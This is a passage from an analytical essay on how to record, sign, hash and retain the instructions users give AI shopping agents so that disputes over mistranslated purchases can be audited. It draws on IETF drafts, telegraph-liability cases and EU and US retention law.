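The shop in Liu and Zhu's example has a weak case for relying on the policy, because its server appears to have set the wrong dates and also received the user's sentence. Under Folkes's rule, the user would not have to accept the purchase. Even under Emery's rule, a receiver with reason to suspect an error may have to investigate, and the token contained both a request for 11 November and a permission that lasted until the 16th.

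The shop could reply that its software processed the token and no employee read the sentence. That might be enough under the wire-transfer rule, but Emery's test is stricter because it covers any sign of a probable error, even if the receiver did not know of the error. Still, Emery was writing about people who read their telegrams, so a court would have to decide whether information that only a machine has processed should count.

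A shop that received a token from an independent server, but not the user's sentence, would have a much better case. Under Emery's rule, it could keep the $50, and the user would have to claim from whoever caused the mistake. Under Folkes's, the user could refuse the sale, and the shop would have to make that claim. Both rules are meant to leave the final cost with the party at fault, but they differ on who must pursue that party and who loses if it can't pay.

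For a $50 purchase, this difference may decide who ends up bearing the cost, because a lawsuit would cost more than it could recover. The user already has a relationship with the provider, while the shop may never have dealt with it. But a large shop may see the same error many times and have more influence over the provider than one customer. A payment network could avoid the problem by requiring participating providers to refund users for proven mistranslations. Shops could then keep sales they had accepted in good faith, and users would not have to go to court over small sums.

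The bank has an even stronger claim to protection than an independent shop. It did not set the terms of the sale or profit from the item, and it paid the amount the mandate allowed. Emery thought an agent should be justified in following telegraphed instructions in good faith as delivered, even if the telegraph company had garbled them. He cited an Illinois decision that required a sheriff to obey a creditor's telegram as it read. A bank that follows a valid payment mandate is in a similar position, unless it knows or has reason to suspect that something is wrong. The network's rules may still require the bank to reverse the payment, but a reversal does not mean that the bank made the mistake.

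### The company and its regulator

Suppose the user worked for a clinic whose permit to buy a restricted product expired on 12 November. The agent's purchase on the 14th was then illegal. The clinic can't defend the purchase to the regulator by showing that the policy allowed it, because the clinic's software can't extend a permit. It also can't rely on the employee's request for a purchase on the 11th, because the agent didn't follow that request.

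The permit governs here, but the other records are still useful. The employee's words suggest that the clinic did not mean to break the rules, which may affect the penalty. The policy and the log show how the purchase got through and whether the same error could have permitted others. If the employee had asked for an illegal purchase and the engine had blocked it, the regulator might object to the request but would have evidence that the clinic's controls worked.

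The clinic might be able to recover a fine from the provider under their contract, but the contract would not normally excuse the clinic from its duty to the regulator. A regulator's approval of a system does not necessarily settle private claims either. In the Arkansas case, Western Union argued that its limits on liability were valid because of a 1910 federal law that let the Interstate Commerce Commission regulate telegraph rates. McCulloch disagreed, holding that Congress had given the Commission power over rates but not over the law of negligence. Maine's court had already taken the opposite view, and in 1919 the U.S. Supreme Court accepted such limits for interstate telegrams. If a regulator approved an agent provider's system today, a user's right to compensation for a mistranslation would similarly depend on what the legislature had authorized the regulator to decide.

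## How to keep the source instruction with the policy

An auditor can test fidelity only if someone has kept the source instruction. But requests to an assistant can reveal an illness, a home address or how much a person is willing to pay, and if every token contained the user's words, every shop's server could log them. A provider can avoid most of this risk by storing the words in one or two protected places and giving everyone else a fingerprint, which hides the words but can later be used to verify them. An outsider can still guess a short instruction from a carelessly made fingerprint. Some laws also require companies to keep conversations that other laws require them to delete.

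### How the OAuth draft lost the user's words

The first version of Liu and Zhu's draft, dated 25 November 2025, puts the signed sentence in both the agent's request and the access token. These tokens are encoded but not encrypted, so any server that receives one can read the sentence.

The credential would also have been hard to use as evidence in the dispute over the $50 purchase. In Liu and Zhu's sample, it expires at 06:00 on 12 November, four days before the permission it supports. They tell verifiers to check the validity period, so software following their steps on 14 November would have rejected the user's sentence but still accepted the token. The verifier must also fetch the public key from a web address that the client controls. An archive would have to store the key too, in case the provider later replaced it.

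In version 01, dated 28 February 2026, Liu and Zhu, now joined by Krishnan, no longer have the agent send the user's words with its proposed policy, though it may add "a hash or identifier" that refers to them. They describe this reference as an optional improvement to the user's experience, because the authorization server could use it to display the original request on the consent page. But the server can't turn a hash back into text. It could use an identifier only if it had somewhere to look it up, and the draft defines neither a field for the reference nor a way to retrieve the text.

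The same revision removed the compiled policy from the token, which now contains only an identifier for a policy registered with the server ("opa-policy-789" in the sample). An auditor who obtains the token therefore has neither the instruction nor the policy, and needs the server operator's help to see either.

Version 02, of 15 March, keeps these changes, but parts of the text still describe the old design. Liu and Zhu include a table in which the audit trail "Records what the user originally said", to prevent disputes such as "I didn't say I wanted to add anything to cart!" The sample audit trail contains a reference to the confirmation record, the label for interpretation, a time and the version number of the consent page, none of which could be used to settle such a dispute. The section on delegation also includes an instruction for agents not to submit the old credential containing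 the user's sentence, although nothing in the new version creates one.

Neither version gives a reason for the removal, but privacy is a likely one. In their July 2026 framework draft, Liu and colleagues warn that the text on a consent page may reveal financial or health matters, and that shops may log it because it travels in the token. They recommend using identifiers for operations instead of plain-language descriptions. The privacy risk is greater with a user's own unedited words.

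However, the recommendation is hard to carry out. Liu and colleagues' evidence draft requires the server to record exactly what it displayed, so a server could obey both documents only by showing the user something like "operation 4417", which nobody could sensibly approve. The framework also refers readers to the evidence draft on how long to keep records and how to reconcile audits with the right to erasure. In the version it cites, Liu and colleagues devote two sentences to privacy and advise implementers to consider the applicable law. Taking the sentence out of the token was sensible, but they never specified where else to keep it.

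### A complete record for 11 November

A usable record lets someone who wasn't involved establish, a year later, what the user said, how the system interpreted it and what the user approved. The example below is for the November instruction, with a corrected policy and invented details where Liu and Zhu give none. All times are in UTC.

| Part | Content | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Source instruction | "Buy something cheap on Nov 11 night", 10 November, 09:50 | User's device, then the provider |
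| Related turns | The assistant asked whether the user wanted anything in particular, and the user replied, "No, surprise me" | User's device, then the provider |
| Language and transcript | Spoken English; name and version of the speech software; fingerprint of the recording | Provider |
| Compiler | Model and version; fingerprint of its standing instructions; its unedited output | Provider |
| Policy | Five clauses, set out in the next table | Authorization server |
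| Confirmed text | "Make one purchase under $50 at online-shop.com between 18:00 on 11 November and 06:00 on 12 November (UTC)", approved 10 November, 09:57 | Authorization server and user's device |
| Links | The phrase behind each clause | Provider |
| Amendment | "Forget it, I found one", 12 November, 00:40; permission revoked at 00:41 | User's device, provider and authorization server |
| Receipts | Proof of when the instruction, policy and amendment entered an independent log | Log operator |

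The related turns show that the user left the choice of product open. Without them, an auditor might suspect that the agent had dropped a condition. The provider selects these turns, so it should number every turn in the conversation and sign the total. An auditor could then see that, for example, turns 3 to 5 are missing and ask for them.

The language field matters because the recorded instruction may be a translation. In Liu and Zhu's first version, the sentence is in English but the proposal's language code is "zh-CN" (mainland Chinese). This may be the phone's setting, but if the user spoke Chinese, the English "original" is already a translation. The usual Chinese word for that part of the day, *wǎnshang*, mainly means the evening, which would support the purchase at 23:30 but not one at three in the morning.

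The provider can use details of the model to find other users whose instructions went through the same software, though an auditor can't use them to reproduce the policy. The standing instructions can also show whether an omission, such as the missing price in the AP2 demonstration, was deliberate.

The provider should add amendments to the record without overwriting anything. A purchase at 00:30 on 12 November was authorised when the agent made it, even though the user cancelled the request ten minutes later. If the provider had replaced the instruction with its latest version, the purchase would look unauthorised.

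### Links from clauses to phrases

The provider can record the links in a small table when it compiles the policy.

| Clause | Phrase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The action is a purchase | "Buy" | Stated |
| One purchase only | "something" | Interpreted |
| Less than 50 US dollars | "cheap" | Default supplied by the agent |
| From 18:00 on 11 November to 06:00 on 12 November, UTC | "Nov 11 night" | Interpreted |
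| Only at online-shop.com | None | Chosen by the agent |

Linking each phrase of the instruction to its policy clause is more useful than one label for the whole instruction, because an investigator can see that the agent supplied the number for "cheap" and chose the shop on its own. Software can also list every phrase that has no matching clause and every clause that has no matching phrase.

Both checks would have found the error in the November token, as long as the links covered its validity period as well as its condition. The condition has a clause for "cheap" and one for "night", but none for "Nov 11". Nothing the user said corresponds to the expiry date of 16 November. Either gap was a good reason to ask the user before issuing the token.

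The sample in version 01 has similar gaps. Its instruction is "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night", but the Rego policy only limits the amount to 50. The token expires at 23:59 on the 11th but takes effect at 10:35 in the morning, so the agent could act before night. The policy also doesn't mention the cart, so as printed it doesn't distinguish adding an item from paying for it.

Links can't establish that a clause is correct. If the agent compiles "size 8" into size 9, the phrase and the clause will still be linked. The finance managers' policy, in which an exception became a separate permission, could also have a link for every phrase. And if the model that misread the instruction also writes the links, it may write links that justify the mistake. The checks are best at catching omissions and additions.

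AWS links generated rules to their source text in two products, at different levels of detail. Its Automated Reasoning checks turn a company document, such as a returns policy, into logical rules and then test a chatbot's answers against them. A fidelity report divides the document into separate statements, lists the statements that support each rule, and gives estimated scores for how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they reflect it. A reviewer who doubts a rule can use these references to find the source text behind it.

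AgentCore's policy generator returns each Cedar policy with the fragment of the administrator's text that the policy addresses. A reviewer can use the fragment to find the right sentence in a long set of instructions. But one fragment may have produced four conditions, and the reviewer then has to work out which words led to which condition. A shopping assistant would need to link each condition to a specific clause, since its user's whole instruction may be one sentence.

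### Who should sign the words

The user who gave an instruction is the best person to sign it. The agent provider's signature alone is weak because, after a complaint, the provider could write a second transcript, backdate it and sign it with the same key. The authorization server's signature could confirm only what the agent sent, because the server did not receive the instruction directly from the user.

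In their later design, Liu and Zhu explicitly treat the agent's software, including the part that builds and signs evidence, as trustworthy, and only the language model as untrustworthy. This assumption is reasonable for a system meant to contain a model's errors. It doesn't work when a user accuses the provider of misrecording an instruction, because it assumes the software recorded the instruction correctly, which is the point in dispute.

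Many phones already keep signing keys in protected hardware and unlock them with a fingerprint or a face. An assistant could display its transcript, let the user change "fifty" to "fifteen", and have the phone sign the corrected sentence. The shop or auditor also has to know that the key belongs to the user. Li (2026) proposes an OAuth extension in which the authorization server confirms the user's public key in the access token, so the shop can use that key to check signed delegation evidence.

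*Agent Delegation Receipts* (Nelson, 2026) gives the user's private key a larger role by making it the only key that can sign the delegation. The aim is to remove the operator as a trusted third party. Before the agent receives control, the user signs an object containing the task's limits, a time window, a fingerprint of the operator's instructions and a commitment to the model's state, and the signed object goes into an append-only log.

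Nelson also claims that the public log can prove any deviation by the operator from its instructions. This is plausible for a limit that software can test, such as the time window. But whether a $48 purchase deviates from "something cheap" depends on how a person reads the words, so a signature can't prove it.

The user's signature is not enough either, because a dishonest user could sign an instruction that the provider never received. The provider should therefore countersign the instruction on accepting the task and return a copy. Neither side could then substitute another text without the other's key. This works only if the provider cannot use the user's key, so the phone's operating system or another company's wallet should hold it. A smart speaker has no screen for checking a transcript, so the best available evidence may be the recording, which is more sensitive than text because it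 contains the user's voice.

### Fingerprints and salts

Once the parties have signed the original instruction, most of them can keep a hash of it instead of a copy. A hash is a short value that a standard function computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different text that gives the same one. If someone later produces the instruction, an auditor can compute its hash and compare it with the one the parties kept.

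A plain hash protects a shopping request far less well than a long random key, because the request is easier to guess. Suppose an employee at the shop has the hash and knows roughly how people talk to assistants. The employee could combine 10,000 products or descriptions, 366 dates and 100 phrasings into 366 million possible requests. A modern graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes a second, so it could test them all in less than a second, and a match would reveal the exact wording. The employee may need fewer guesses, since the order already shows the product and the date.

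A salted hash prevents this. The user's device generates a long random value, the salt, and joins it to the text before hashing:

`c = SHA-256(salt ‖ text)`

where `‖` means that one follows the other. With a salt of 128 bits there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tested ten billion a second would need around 10²¹ years to try them all for just one candidate sentence. To prove the instruction later, the holder reveals the salt and the text, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

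The salt must stay secret for this to work. Websites often store salts next to hashed passwords, even though an intruder could steal both, because the salts are mainly there to prevent an attack on every password at once. An instruction is much easier to guess than a good password, so its salt must be kept with the protected text and out of the token. The user and the provider should each keep a copy of the salt, because a provider with the only copy could make an inconvenient instruction unprovable by losing it.

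The same method can protect each part of the record separately. SD-JWT, an IETF format for selective disclosure, gives each field that can be hidden its own salt, and the issuer signs the list of hashes. The holder can reveal one field with its salt and leave the others hidden. In the November record, a shop could see the policy and the confirmed text. An auditor investigating a complaint about price could also see the instruction and the link for "cheap", and the amendment could stay hidden from both because neither would need it.

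Separate hashes also help with deletion. Slides for an IETF working group on conversation records list the ability to remove one entry containing personal data while keeping the rest of an agent's trace. Removing an entry invalidates a signature that covers the trace's full text. If the signature covers a list of salted hashes instead, the custodian can delete the entry and its salt, and an auditor can still verify the rest.

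Selective disclosure can mislead the auditor. A provider might reveal "Buy something cheap" and withhold a later turn in which the user said "under $20, I mean". If the turns are numbered, the auditor can see that something is missing, and an audit rule could require both parties to reveal every turn linked to the disputed clause. Parties should also be able to hide only whole turns, because hiding single words could turn "no leather" into "leather".

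### Records outside the provider's control

A provider that stores all the records can still delete one. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes an auditing service that is independent of the agent. The Internet-Draft, which reached its second version on 7 September 2026, argues that an agent's records of itself can be useful but can't, on their own, give outsiders proof that its operator can't deny.

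Their example resembles the November dispute. A user asks for a cheap flight, the user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, and that agent contacts an airline's. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. Unless someone has linked the request to the later steps, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault or whom to ask for a refund.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four kinds of record:

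- Interaction records contain prompts, replies, approvals and refusals.
- Action records describe what happened where the action took effect, for example at the shop's server.
- Delegation records show who passed authority to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorization transition records show when a permission began, changed or ended.

The records share a trace identifier, and each can refer to the one that led to it, so an auditor can work back from a payment to the user's sentence. The transition records, read in order, show which permission was in force at any moment. They would show that the user cancelled at 00:40 on 12 November, after a purchase at 00:30 and before one at 00:45. The shop's record describes the request that reached the shop, so an auditor can use it to check independently what the agent reports having sent.

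For important records, Kühlewind and Birkholz add a transparency log, which lets an operator add entries but not remove them undetected. A common design hashes every entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. The receipt for an entry contains the few hashes needed to recompute the root, about 20 in a log of a million entries. Changing an old entry changes the root, so anyone who has kept an earlier root or a receipt can detect the change.

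The log doesn't have to contain the user's words. Kühlewind and Birkholz want future record formats to allow an entry that holds only a hash of the conversation, with the text stored elsewhere under restricted access. The hash of a one-sentence instruction would need a salt. They also propose encrypting some details for a particular auditor. Even then, an entry shows when an interaction took place, and a shared trace identifier could let several companies connect one person's activities. One remedy they suggest is a different identifier for each service.

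A log can prove that a transcript existed by a certain time, but not that it was accurate or the only one. A dishonest provider could register one transcript with a $20 limit and another with a $50 limit, then produce whichever suited it. The user's signature would expose the false one. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture also fails if a service refuses to record what it did or if the operators in every role collude. Their architecture also lets an agent run its own audit store and exchange records with the agents it deals with, which is simpler but requires more trust in the company being audited.

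The formats are still at an early stage. The main candidate for recording the user's conversation is *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, which Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) revised on 31 August. The February text, IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), describes a signed record of messages, tool calls, reasoning traces and system events. Howe distinguishes the conversation among people and the agent from the agent's internal session, which includes the prompts it received and the tools it used. An auditor needs records of both to find a condition that the user stated and the agent then left out.

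Other proposals focus on what the agent did. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) describes signed receipts, each linked to the previous one by a hash, that record the action, the principal, the policy and the verdict. An auditor would still need the original instruction to check whether the policy matches it.

### Duties to keep and duties to delete

No general rule requires a company to keep the instructions that people give its agents. Of the rules that come closest, some cover the wording of the instructions and others cover only the system's logs.

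| Rule | What the company must keep | Does it cover the user's words? | Usual minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic event logs from high-risk AI systems | Not expressly | Six months |
| US SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | Brokers' records of customers' orders and business communications | Yes, if they concern the firm's business | Three years |
| EU MiFID II, Article 16 | Investment firms' calls and electronic messages about client orders | Yes | Five years |
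| Court preservation order | Whatever the court specifies | If the order includes conversations | Until the court lifts it |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires providers of these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 places a similar duty on the organisations that use them. A log of allowed and denied actions might satisfy all three articles. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 also requires a record of the input that led to a match, which suggests that legislators name the input when they want companies to keep it. Ordinary shopping isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although assessing a person's creditworthiness is.

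An amending law has also delayed these duties, moving the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A provider that waited for the rules to apply would have no reason to keep instructions now, and might later find that the duties never covered instructions.

Financial rules are closer to what an auditor of agents needs. American brokers must keep a record of each order and its terms, along with communications about their business. European investment firms must record calls and messages about client orders, even if no trade results, and keep them for five years, which a regulator can extend to seven. If a client told a broker's AI agent to "sell some of the tech shares if they start to slide", the firm would probably have to keep that sentence as well as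 the order the agent made from it. These rules exist because an order ticket written by the broker is poor evidence of what the client asked for.

Under Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank's record that someone used a payment instrument doesn't necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. The article doesn't require the bank to keep the customer's conversation with an agent, but a bank or provider that has only an enforcement log may be unable to prove authorisation.

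The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what is relevant and necessary for their purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. A provider can usually justify keeping the conversation turns that define a purchase while a refund or a claim is possible. It would find it much harder to justify storing every conversation indefinitely in case a remark from October helped explain what the user meant by "cheap".

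People can also ask a company to erase their data, but the company can refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal duty or to establish or defend a legal claim. A provider could refuse to erase the November instruction while the user was disputing the purchase. If the provider erased an instruction at the user's request and the user later complained that the agent had ignored it, the provider would need a record of the request to explain why the instruction was missing.

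Nobody can erase an entry from an append-only log, which is the strongest reason for putting only salted hashes there. When the provider no longer has a reason to keep an instruction, it can delete the text and every copy of the salt it holds. Nobody can then test guesses against the remaining hash. European regulators have generally treated hashed personal data as still personal while someone can connect it to an individual, so the provider should also delete the account number or other identifier that links the entry to the user.

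A court can override a company's plans to delete data. In May 2025, in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The duty to keep preserving new logs ended that September. She later ordered OpenAI to give the other side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The users had no part in the case. An agent provider that keeps millions of instructions for its own disputes should expect lawyers in other disputes to ask for them.

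For the $50 purchase of 14 November, a provider could keep the full record until the shop's return period and the period for disputing the card payment had both passed. Card networks commonly allow about 120 days for disputes, which would end in mid-March 2026. If nobody had complained and no court or financial rule required the provider to keep the record longer, it could then delete the words of the instruction and its copy of the salt. The user's claim against the provider may last years longer under contract law, but the GDPR doesn't oblige people to erase their own private records. A user who kept the countersigned instruction and its salt on their phone could still prove what they had asked for.
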